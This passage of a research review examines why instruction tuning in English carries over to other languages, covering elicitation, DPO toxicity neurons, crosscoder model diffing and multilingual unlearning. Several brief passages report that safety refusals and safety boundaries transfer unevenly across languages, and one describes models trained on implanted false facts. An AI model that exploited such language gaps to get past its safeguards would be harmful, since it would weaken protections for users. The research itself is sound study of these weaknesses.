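|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.62 | 4.06 | 4.45 |
| English, Spanish and French (average) | 3.30 | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 |

The first two rows are averages for Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B. The Basque row is for a version of Llama 3.1 further pretrained on Basque, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. In each row, three examples closed between half and two thirds of the gap between the base model and the tuned one.

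Base models can therefore respond to requests in several languages, but unreliably. Given only the request, EuroLLM either failed to stop or wrote irrelevant computer code in 19.1% of its French answers and 15.2% of its Spanish ones. Even with examples in the prompt, small models fell further short of their tuned versions than larger ones did. In English, the average gap was 0.91 points for two models with fewer than 2 billion weights and 0.39 for the two larger ones. Tuning may teach a small model more, or a few examples may not bring out everything it can do. Some of the ability could also come from instruction data in pretraining rather than from ordinary text alone.

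Refusals were less consistent across languages. One of the three examples showed how to handle an unsafe request. In English, it helped raise the Llama model's safety score from 1.95 to 4.79, close to the tuned model's 4.93. In Spanish, the score with examples was only 3.69, while the tuned model again scored 4.93. This resembles the contrast that puzzled Leike, although here the refusals came from a prompt rather than training.

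Better evidence that tuning isn't tied to one language comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*. They subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of its chat version, which gives the total change that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning had made:

τ = θ_chat − θ_base.

They then pretrained a copy of the 13-billion-weight base model on another 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and added τ to its weights. The resulting model followed instructions in Chinese. GPT-4 gave it an average score of 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for the same Chinese model tuned directly on about 80,000 Chinese examples. With a different Chinese version of the model, direct tuning scored higher, 7.58 to 7.07.

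So a change taken from a model built mainly for English worked about as well in Chinese as tuning in Chinese did, which the account predicts. But τ contains a number for each of the model's 13 billion weights, so this result doesn't show that the change was small or simple.

### How much information tuning adds

Critics of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more tuning data, long after the first 1,000 examples. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition based on the length of a computer program. For a model with weights θ, the complexity of reaching a score δ on a task T is

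C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P, θ) ≥ δ },

the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score with the model's help. The program can contain a prompt, some tuning data or a set of changes to the weights. No method can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, which give an upper limit.

About 500 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph, were enough to raise Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of English-to-French translation. For instruction following, the base model needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score, 68.5% on a test with conditions that a program can check. With randomly set weights in place of pretrained ones, the best score was 26.6%. After the developers' own instruction tuning, about a kilobyte was enough to get close to the best result. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining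 makes good performance reachable and later training makes it reachable with far fewer bytes, though they note that the later training included data for this test.

Three megabytes is tiny next to the terabytes of text used in pretraining, but it is as much text as several long novels. Even a short instruction can be tied to one language. "Always answer in English" takes 24 bytes, and a model that followed it would answer German questions in English. The small amount of information in tuning therefore doesn't guarantee that tuning will transfer to other languages.

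### Translating questions without answering them

If a model can already do a task in many languages, training that contains no answers might be enough to bring that ability out. In *Getting More from Less*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They trained Mistral-7B to translate 10,000 of the reviews from Chinese into English, without labels showing which were positive. Then they had it classify other reviews in 20 languages, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

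Average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.5%. The largest gains were in languages absent from the training data, such as Icelandic (63.2% to 84.0%) and Swahili (58.0% to 75.8%). Translating Japanese and Italian reviews into Chinese also raised the average, to 90.3%, so the target language did not have to be English.

In another test, the examples in the prompt used "ox" for positive reviews and "horse" for negative ones. The base model did no better than guessing, at 50.4%, but models trained to translate from two languages scored 72% to 78%, even though the translation data contained neither the labels nor the task. Zhang and colleagues infer, in the terms of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that training on questions in a few languages can activate the right format in many.

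Better links between languages cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy on English reviews also rose, from 89.2% to 95.2%. The model may partly have become used to this kind of text. Training on questions from a different task helped less, which supports this. When Qwen1.5-14B had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, training it to translate questions from that task raised its average from 66.9% to between 71% and 73%. After training to translate product reviews instead, it scored between 66% and 69%.

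The training language also mattered more than the account suggests. After training on Swahili alone, Mistral's accuracy rose to 81.2% in Swahili but fell from 83.0% to 51.4% in Thai and from 81.6% to 64.4% in Hindi. Its average accuracy over all 20 languages was slightly below the base model's. Training on Swahili and Hindi together avoided the loss in Thai, where accuracy was 87.0%. Bringing out an existing ability should not make a model guess in Thai, so training on Swahili alone must also have changed something that other languages depend on.

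### Learning the format of a test

A model can also improve in a new language because it has learned how the test works. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (June 2026) suggests that this explains much of the transfer that multiple-choice benchmarks measure. The researchers tuned seven models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested the models in three languages related to Arabic (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and in Japanese, Korean and French.

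The languages related to Arabic did not gain the most, as they should have if the models had transferred knowledge of Arabic. Two models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family improved greatly in almost every language, and the larger one gained 33 points in French, about the same as its average. The other five models gained 2.3 points or less on average. The worse a model did in a language before tuning, the more it generally gained. Once the researchers took this into account, the relatives of Arabic gained 8.2 points less than the other languages.

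They then gave five of the models, without any tuning, the chance to reason step by step before answering. The table shows average accuracy over the six test languages:

| Model | Before | After tuning on Arabic | With reasoning, no tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
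| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

The models that gained most from tuning also gained most from reasoning. In the standard test, a model had to give the number of its answer immediately. The researchers conclude that the GPT-OSS models understood the passages but could not express their understanding in the required form, and that tuning and reasoning both solved this problem. This is convincing for French, because the larger model reached 96% with reasoning and no tuning.

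It is less certain for the other languages, because reasoning can also help a model answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Qwen3-8B gained 16 points in Maltese from reasoning but lost 2 from tuning, so the two do not always have the same effect. Every prompt began with the same Arabic instruction, whatever the language of the passage, and the models may have gained partly by learning to follow it. In Amharic, the larger GPT-OSS model reached only 52% after tuning, which suggests that learning the format cannot make up for weak knowledge of a language.

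These results support the elicitation account but make the transfer less impressive. The models carried over a way of answering, but the answers were digits, which are the same in every test language. To write a story in French, a model must also choose French and keep to it.

### Why 1,000 English examples fell short in other languages

Chirkova and Nikoulina tuned Llama 2 on the 1,000 LIMA examples that did so well in English, but the results in other languages were poor. This is the hardest finding to reconcile with the elicitation account. If the base model could already respond in French, and tuning only had to make it more likely to do so, 1,000 examples should have been enough for French as well.

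A defender of the account could reply that language is part of the format. Response tuning works by making a certain kind of response more likely, and every response in LIMA is in English. This would explain why the model so often answered French requests in English.

It would not explain why even the answers in the right language averaged only 1.47 out of 2 for logical coherence, compared with 1.93 in English. Training on LIMA either harmed the model's ability to write in other languages or failed to bring it out.

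The reply also has to explain why Dolly worked, since Dolly was in English too. The likely difference is that training repeated the LIMA examples many more times than the Dolly ones. Repetition does no obvious harm in English, since Zhou and colleagues kept a version of their model that had gone through the data between five and ten times.

Hewitt and colleagues' narrow tasks show the same two outcomes. A model tuned on poems still answered ordinary questions normally, whereas one tuned on chess games played chess whatever the request. They suspect this happened partly because nearly all the games open in one of a few ways, which makes the pattern easy to learn. A model may likewise default to English after seeing the same 1,000 answers again and again. This is only an analogy, but it shows that the account lacks a way to tell in advance whether tuning will bring out a general ability or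 impose a habit from the training data.

One test would be to give the base model and the LIMA-tuned model the same French requests, with three French examples in each prompt. If the base model did better, that would mean tuning on LIMA had suppressed an existing ability.

### What the account leaves open

If a base model used separate neurons to answer English and French questions, tuning it in English might bring out only the English ability, even though both existed before tuning. Elicitation therefore explains transfer between languages only if pretraining gave them something in common for tuning to act on. The elicitation account does not address why pretraining would do that, which is a question about the training data.

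The evidence also doesn't identify what tuning activates inside the model, because it consists almost entirely of what models write and the probabilities they assign to it. The three handwritten rules change only the probabilities of the next word, not the model's internal processing. Real tuning might do something similar in the last few layers, or it might change how the middle layers respond to a request. Both changes would look like elicitation to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

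## How a change learned in English reaches other languages

When a model is tuned on English requests, the effect on its responses to German ones depends on how much its internal states for the two languages have in common. In the most direct experiment on this, researchers used only English examples to train models to write less toxic text, and traced the effect to 36 neurons that respond to many languages.

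### A worked illustration

In an idealised example, a weight matrix W turns an activation x into the output Wx. Suppose an English request produces the activation e, and moving the output in some direction d would reduce the training error. Gradient descent then adds η d eᵀ to W, where η is the step size. This update moves the output for any activation x by η d (e · x). The output moves by η d (e · e) for the English request and by η d (e · g) for a German request with activation g.

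We can write e = c + l_e and g = c + l_g, where c is what the two requests share, such as the instruction to summarise a text. The vectors l_e and l_g belong to the two languages and are at right angles to c and to each other. If e and g have length 1, then e · g = c · c, the squared length of c. The German output therefore moves 80% as far as the English one if c · c is 0.8, and 30% as far if it is 0.3.

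The change d shifts the model's English and German outputs in the same direction, whether or not that suits German. If d makes the model more likely to answer a request than to continue with another request, it helps in German too. But if d makes English words more likely, the model is more likely to answer German requests in English. Tuning on English examples encourages both changes, because each response is an answer and is written in English.

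Adding a second training language makes the German output move further relative to the English output. Suppose training takes an equal step, again in direction d, for a French request f = c + l_f. With the overlap of 0.8, the two steps together move the English output by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 units and the German output by 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 units. German now moves 89% as far as English, because both steps act on c but only one acts on l_e. This fits the finding that a little variety in the tuning languages helps languages not used in tuning.

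The calculation covers one step in one matrix. Real training takes many steps and updates all the layers together, so e and g change too. Neurons also respond nonlinearly, so a change that activates a neuron for English may leave it inactive for German. Common training algorithms rescale the step for each weight separately, so real updates do not have exactly the form η d eᵀ.

The overlap of 0.8 is similar to a measurement by Schut and colleagues, who built steering vectors for the same topic from different languages and found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between them (for vectors of length 1, this equals the dot product). But each steering vector was the difference between two activations in one language, which cancels much of what is specific to that language. The activations for whole requests may overlap by a different amount.

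### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether a change learned in English reaches other languages, and then looked for the cause inside the model. Their training data consisted of 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt x, a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, DPO minimises

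−log σ(β [log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))]),

where p is the model during training, p₀ is the model before it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far p may drift from p₀. The loss falls as the non-toxic continuation gains probability relative to the toxic one.

The researchers then tested six models on about 1,000 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

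| Model | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion weights) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | Adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8 billion) | Adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Toxicity fell less in the larger models, probably because of how they were trained. To save memory, the researchers froze these models' weights and trained only adapters, which are added matrices with less than 2% as many weights as the model. When they trained the smaller BLOOM model both ways for the same number of steps, the version with adapters remained more toxic.

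The training reduced fluency. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model, rose from 18.7 to 23.7 for mGPT's continuations. Part of this rise may be unavoidable, because a toxic continuation is often the natural one after a toxic prompt.

Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training a model to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to a high-resource language such as Chinese. Their own training taught a model to avoid certain content when continuing a text, whereas refusing also requires the model to recognise that a request is harmful.

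### Neurons that respond to many languages

A neuron adds f(w_in · x) w_out to the residual stream. Its input vector w_in can make it activate on text in several languages, and its output vector w_out can promote words in several languages. Li and colleagues looked for neurons in mGPT with both properties.

The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that consists of one direction in the model's activations, to predict whether an English comment was toxic from its average last-layer activation. It was right for 94% of held-out comments, but labeling every comment non-toxic would have been right about 90% of the time. They then picked the 100 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, whose output vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Of these, 36 were active on average while the model continued toxic English prompts.

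The researchers compared these neurons' output vectors with the stored token vectors, as the logit lens does, to see which words the neurons promote. One neuron promoted words about sex in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian. Another promoted words about propaganda and corruption in several languages. The researchers could not assign a theme to more than a third of the 36 neurons, so the evidence is patchier than these examples suggest.

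Interventions provided a stronger test. Adding a fixed amount to the activations of four neurons made the model continue "I want to" with sexually explicit text in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Subtracting from the activations of all 36 neurons reduced the average toxicity score over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had reduced mGPT's score from 0.121 to 0.028. The two experiments generated text differently, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the reductions are similar in size.

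Li and colleagues also compared the neurons' activity before and after DPO. Before training, the 36 neurons were active on toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages, although the researchers had chosen them using English text. After training on English, their average activity was lower in all 17 languages.

This is a plausible explanation of how training in English makes Korean output less toxic. The same neurons contribute to toxic text in both languages, and training makes them less active in both. The experiment doesn't establish which changes in the weights made them less active. A neuron's activity depends on w_in · x, so it can fall because training changed w_in or because it changed earlier layers and therefore x. Earlier work on English, which Li and colleagues cite, found that DPO leaves a model able to write toxic text but stops it from activating the neurons involved.

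### Sentence matching as a measure of overlap

If a neuron's activity depends on w_in · x, training in English should have more effect on a language whose activations resemble the English ones. Li and colleagues tested this prediction with sentence retrieval, using 200 toxic English prompts and their translations into another language. For each translation, they found the English prompt with the most similar activation, and they checked how often this was the original prompt. They averaged the results over all layers of mGPT.

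Languages with higher retrieval accuracy had larger percentage drops in toxicity. The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for the smaller and larger BLOOM models, and 0.78 for Llama 2. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest accuracy and the largest drops in mGPT. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest drops.

A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between languages, and it doesn't show that the overlap causes the transfer. The four languages with the smallest drops also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, and most of those with the largest drops are related to English and use the same script. Retrieval accuracy may partly be a proxy for these properties, which researchers have also studied as predictors of transfer.

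The neuron experiments covered one small model, one training method and one behaviour. They left out low-resource languages because the toxicity classifier did not support them. Toxicity may also be an unusually easy case, since a few dozen neurons could be enough to control it. No comparable set of neurons is known for instruction following.

### Learning the same task in different languages

Another approach is to train separate copies of a model on the same task in different languages, then compare what each copy learned. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) did this in *CoCo-CoLa* with three Llama models and Gemma-3-4B, using factual questions in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The questions were translations of one another, so the copies of each model differed only in the language of their training data.

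Accuracy rose in every language. In the smallest Llama model, it went from 13% to 38% in English and from 11% to 40% in French, but only from 5% to 21% in Hindi. The test questions required different facts from the training questions, so the models must have drawn on knowledge from pretraining.

For each pair of languages, the researchers divided the number of questions answered correctly in both by the number answered correctly in at least one. The average was about 60%. If a model answered 40% of questions correctly in each language, and success in one were unrelated to success in the other, the figure would be 25%. A model can therefore answer many of the same questions in both languages. Some of this overlap could arise even if the model stored facts separately for each language, because a fact that is common in English text is often common in French text too.

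Training in one language also improved performance in the others, but models sometimes gave the right answer in the wrong language, which hid part of the gain. To find out where a model learns to answer in a given language, the researchers took a model tuned on English and trained only its final layers on French. It then did about as well as a model trained entirely on French, in accuracy and in answering in French. For this task, English training had evidently supplied most of what the model needed for French, apart from changes in the late layers that affect the output.

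The updates themselves may be less alike than these results suggest. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) compared adapters trained on the same task in different languages and, contrary to expectation, found fairly low cosine similarity between the updates, even for English and German.

The worked illustration shows why this low similarity need not prevent transfer. If an English update is η d eᵀ, a German one is η d′ gᵀ, and all four vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity between the updates is (d · d′)(e · g). When e and g overlap by 0.8 but the desired output directions, d and d′, overlap by only 0.5, the similarity is 0.4. The English update still moves the German output 80% as far as it moves the English output, though partly in a direction that suits English better. Adapters also start from random values, so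 two trained on the same English data could differ. Measuring that difference would show how much of the low similarity comes from language.

### Which layers tuning changes

Rahmati and colleagues also measured how much each part of the model had changed, using the average absolute difference between its weights before and after training. Most of the change was in attention, in the last six layers of the smallest Llama model and the last 14 of the other three models. In three of the four models, the MLPs in those layers also changed substantially for every language except English. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, they changed a lot for English too. They suspect that the extra changes for other languages help the model write in those languages.

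Smaller weight changes may matter more than larger ones. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained 1,070 models from 12 base models, using only English data. Weight changes grew towards the top layers, but those about 60% of the way from the input to the output correlated best with improved performance. The updates were also most similar between models at about that depth.

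In these experiments, training in English also raised scores on Japanese and Chinese variants of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Datasets that helped more on the English exam generally helped more on the other two. This fits the idea that useful changes happen in the shared middle layers, but Harada and colleagues did not test whether changes in those layers caused the gains in Japanese. Some of the gains may also come from better handling of the exam format, which *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* found could account for much apparent transfer.

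The largest change can also be in the middle of the network when measured in activations instead of weights. In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), translation training changed activations most at layer 12, where their similarity score with the base model's activations was 0.91. Training on more languages moved the activations further from the base model's.

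Weights and activity also often change most in different parts of a model. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared two differently tuned Qwen2.5 models across 11 languages. For each language, the researchers identified the 1% of channels, or positions in the activation vectors, where activity differed most between the models, and the 1% where the weights differed most. The two sets overlapped more than chance would produce, but often by less than 10% and at most by about 25%. One reason for such a mismatch is that a small change in an early weight can have large effects later in the model. A map of weight changes therefore doesn't show which computations changed.

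Training on other languages can also change the parts of a model that are specific to those languages. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to translate from Indian languages into English, the number of neurons specific to Hindi input rose from 542 to 1,004, and the number specific to Tamil input rose from 950 to 2,562.

Such changes can nevertheless make a model's activations more similar across languages. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on training only selected neurons for 12 languages. The activations for translated sentences then had an average similarity of 90.5 out of 100, compared with 87.3 after training the whole model. Better conversion into the shared representations may explain the higher similarity. English tuning, by contrast, relies on whatever conversion the base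 model already has.

### Comparing models feature by feature

Measurements of layers show where a model changed but not what the change means. Model diffing tries to describe the change in terms of recognisable features. A common tool is the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one list of features. Given matching activations x_base and x_tuned, it computes

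z = TopK(½(E_base x_base + E_tuned x_tuned))

x̂_base = D_base z

x̂_tuned = D_tuned z.

The matrices E turn activations into feature strengths, TopK keeps only the strongest, and the matrices D reconstruct each model's activations from those. Training minimises the errors in the reconstructions, x̂_base and x̂_tuned.

Each feature i has one output vector for the base model and one for the tuned model. To tell whether tuning introduced the feature, researchers compare the lengths of these vectors:

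R_i = ‖d_i,tuned‖ / (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,tuned‖).

A score near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a score near 1 means mainly the tuned model uses it. For example, if the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, the score is 0.9.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes. A feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the error more than one that helps rebuild only the tuned model's, so training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this by reserving some features for each model. Comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. On artificial data with known differences, their method found more of the real differences but usually also reported more false ones.

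In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations. They applied the method to ten models with narrow training, such as one that had learned false facts about baking. In each, they found features they could steer to strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. Earlier work had found directions that exist in both models but become reliably active only after tuning, so a feature that seems to belong only to the tuned model may not be new. Kassem and colleagues therefore also steered the base models to check whether the behaviour was already available there.

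It can be hard to separate the features a model gains through reinforcement learning from those it already had. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools. Amplifying one feature reserved for the trained model raised its rate of choosing the right tool by 65 percentage points on 40 test prompts. Amplifying 38 shared features raised it by 62.5 points, so the ability was not confined to features reserved for the trained model.

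Passing the base model's activations through the crosscoder also raised its rate from zero to 6.8%, without any change to the model's weights. The crosscoder had been trained on tool-use examples, so it may have added some of this ability. The same processing raised the trained model's rate from 19% to 50%, so the crosscoder is not a neutral way to measure either model.

A simpler method subtracts the base model's activations from the tuned model's and interprets the difference directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied this method to the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. The average difference often revealed what the model had been trained on. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words decoded from the difference included "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science".

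The researchers suspect that such obvious traces are a form of overfitting, since mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for chat models in research on how tuning works. A clear result from training on baking facts may therefore be weak evidence about instruction tuning, which covers many kinds of request.

### Training in one language and looking inside in another

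None of these model-diffing experiments compared the effect of a change across languages. The closest work is on facts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about 200 invented authors, using one language at a time. They then trained the models to forget some of the authors and compared the internal changes in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

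New facts at first seemed barely to carry over. After training in English, Qwen2.5-7B scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the authors selected for forgetting, but only between 10 and 15 in German, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. When the researchers asked in German but told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. For the other three languages, it rose by 27 to 30 points. The model had linked the questions to the facts but often could not express the answers in the language of the question.

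Xiang and colleagues trained models to forget an author, using direct preference optimization with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. One model had learned the facts in Turkish. Training it in English to forget them lowered its Turkish score from 99 to 44. Its English score was only 11 before this training, so the training reduced access to facts that the model could hardly state in English. Its answers about other authors barely changed, so it had not simply become more inclined to say "I don't know".

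The researchers then compared the activations for the same questions before and after forgetting. In all five languages, the early and middle layers remained very similar, and the main differences appeared in the later layers. But when they plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, those for Chinese questions before and after forgetting were already clearly separated by layer 10, so where a change appears to begin depends partly on how it is measured.

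They also tested whether the change in English matched the change elsewhere. They used English questions about different authors to calculate the average shift in activations that forgetting produces. Subtracting this shift from the model's activations restored more than half of the lost performance in English and part of it in the other languages. Random shifts of the same size restored much less performance. This is good evidence that training in English produced an internal change with a similar role in several languages. The researchers used the forgotten facts to tune how strongly they applied the subtraction, so the recovery is a best case.

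As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tuned a base model to follow instructions in English and compared the resulting internal change across languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* compares base and tuned models in many languages, but only for subject-verb agreement, where tuning left the similarity between languages largely unchanged.

The experiment would not need new methods. Researchers could tune a base model on English requests, then give both versions the same requests in English, German and Swahili. For each language L, they would calculate the average shift

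s_L = average of (h_tuned − h_base),

where h is the activation at a chosen layer. If English tuning acts on a shared mechanism, the shifts for English and German should point in similar directions. Adding the English shift to the base model should then make it follow German requests more often, and subtracting it from the tuned model should have the opposite effect. A shift taken from unrelated English training would serve as a control.

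Comparing how training affects different languages requires prompts in each of them. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small chat models on harmless data in nine languages, one language at a time. They measured how far training moved each model's internal boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models. But they used only English prompts for this measurement, and English training should affect English activations most. The result therefore doesn't show that English training would cause the largest shift for prompts in Hindi.

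Hawkins and colleagues' results also show that the size of a shift is not enough to predict how a model will behave. English training often moved the boundary furthest, yet the models' willingness to answer harmful requests changed little. Smaller shifts went with more compliance in the Llama models and more refusals in the larger Gemma and Qwen models. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of narrowly trained models, found that internal changes earlier researchers had linked to misbehaviour did not consistently accompany it. The decisive test for instruction following is therefore whether adding or removing the English shift changes how the model responds to a German request.

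## Why the transfer is uneven, and whether internal similarity predicts it

A model tuned in English gains more in some languages than in others. A skill can fail to transfer to Japanese, for example, because tuning in English gives the model no direct practice in mapping Japanese text to the representations that languages share, or in producing Japanese text from them.

Researchers have looked inside models for the causes of three common failures: recalling some facts only in English, answering in the wrong language, and reasoning less well in low-resource languages. They mostly studied fully trained models, so their results concern the gaps that remain after training. Others have tested whether training in English improves a model's performance more in languages whose internal representations are closer to those of English.

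### Facts that a model recalls only in English

Human graders found Llama 2's answers less accurate outside English, even when the answers were fluent. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of such errors in Llama-3.2-3B. They collected 2,862 facts in six languages and had the model complete sentences such as "The main religion in Thailand is". It gave the right answer 21.3% of the time.

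When the model answered correctly in another language, the logit lens usually ranked the English answer first at around layer 21, and the answer in the target language overtook it only in the last few layers. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model did not convert it to the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer did not rank first in either language. Some of those errors may involve facts that the model also gets wrong in English.

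The conversion errors did not come from a simple inability to translate. When the researchers explicitly asked for a translation of the same answers, the model got 56.1% right. Both tasks relied on the MLPs in layers 22 to 27, but the neurons' activity in the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated the difference

Δ = (average activation on translation prompts) − (average activation on recall prompts)

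and added it to the residual stream at layer 21 while the model recalled facts. Among the cases where the English answer had appeared, the share that ended in the right answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. Chinese, Japanese and Korean gained more than French and Spanish, which had less to gain.

For the remaining errors, the researchers looked at an earlier step. In English, the lens at the last token often shows the word for what the question asks about, such as "religion", before it shows the answer. At layer 16, this happened on 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Putting five solved examples in the prompt narrowed the difference, so the researchers derived a second steering vector from such examples. With both vectors, accuracy rose by 19 points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

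These gains are better evidence than the lens readings, which can make a shared representation look English. They show that the model already had much of the knowledge it seemed to lack, but prompts in other languages did not activate the mechanisms for recalling and expressing it strongly enough.

Further training can also improve the conversion into the language of the answer. In an example from *PolyFact* (2026), a model answering in Spanish ranked "London" high and "Londres" low in its late layers. After reinforcement learning aimed at consistent recall across languages, "Londres" ranked above "London". Tuning in English alone would not reward this conversion, because English answers don't need it.

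### Two-step questions and misdirected attention

Some questions require a model to find one fact before it can look up another. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country of citizenship. In English, the model answered "Washington". In Italian, it misidentified her as Canadian and answered "Toronto", although Canada's capital is Ottawa.

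To find the parts involved, the researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Let a_ref be a component's activation on a prompt that the model answers correctly, and a_err its activation on one that it gets wrong. If M measures how far the output has moved towards the right answer, the component's estimated effect is

∇M · (a_ref − a_err),

where ∇M is the rate at which M changes with the activation, measured on the wrong run. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every component at once, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each. The researchers then repeated the calculation backwards from the important components to find what had influenced them.

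Many of the important neurons were the same across languages. One, for example, responded to mentions of the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. But the same head could behave differently in different languages. In the Anna Faris example, one head picked up the signal for the United States in English but for Canada in Italian.

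Sun and colleagues conclude that the facts sit in shared neurons and that attention fails to route the question to them. When they strengthened the neurons for the United States and weakened those for Canada, the Italian answer changed to "Washington", but that alone is weak evidence about the cause of the mistake. Switching off 50 of the neurons or 40 of the attention heads reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off random ones made little difference. This shows that the model needs these parts for the task, but not that the heads cause the gap between languages.

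The researchers then retrained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had answered correctly only in English. They compared this with retraining the whole model and with retraining the 100 heads that their method ranked lowest. The table gives accuracy on new questions, with the average taken over eight languages:

| Parts retrained | English | Japanese | Arabic | Italian | Average |
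|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Whole model | 12.3% | 22.4% | 13.3% | 18.8% | 15.2% |
| 40 most important heads | 27.4% | 20.3% | 13.6% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| 100 least important heads | 26.7% | 17.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 17.6% |

Retraining the whole model helped Japanese most but nearly halved accuracy in English. It also cut the English score on MMLU from 74.7% to 6.1%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Retraining the 40 heads left the MMLU score almost unchanged, at 74.1%.

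The last row of the table is a problem for the routing account. Retraining the heads that were supposed to matter least produced about two thirds of the average gain, so most of the improvement did not depend on repairing the heads the method had singled out. Accuracy in English also rose by more than four points, although the English routing was supposedly intact. Some of the gain may have come from the model learning how to handle such questions. The claim that knowledge is present but inaccessible can only apply to questions the model answers correctly in English, which were fewer than a quarter of the test.

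The experiment is more convincing as evidence of transfer. Retraining the 40 heads in any one of seven languages raised accuracy in all seven. Retraining on Arabic questions even raised accuracy more in Vietnamese (5.6 points) than in Arabic (3.7 points). We would expect this if training changes parts of the model that the languages share, though those parts evidently extend well beyond the 40 heads.

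### Answers in the wrong language

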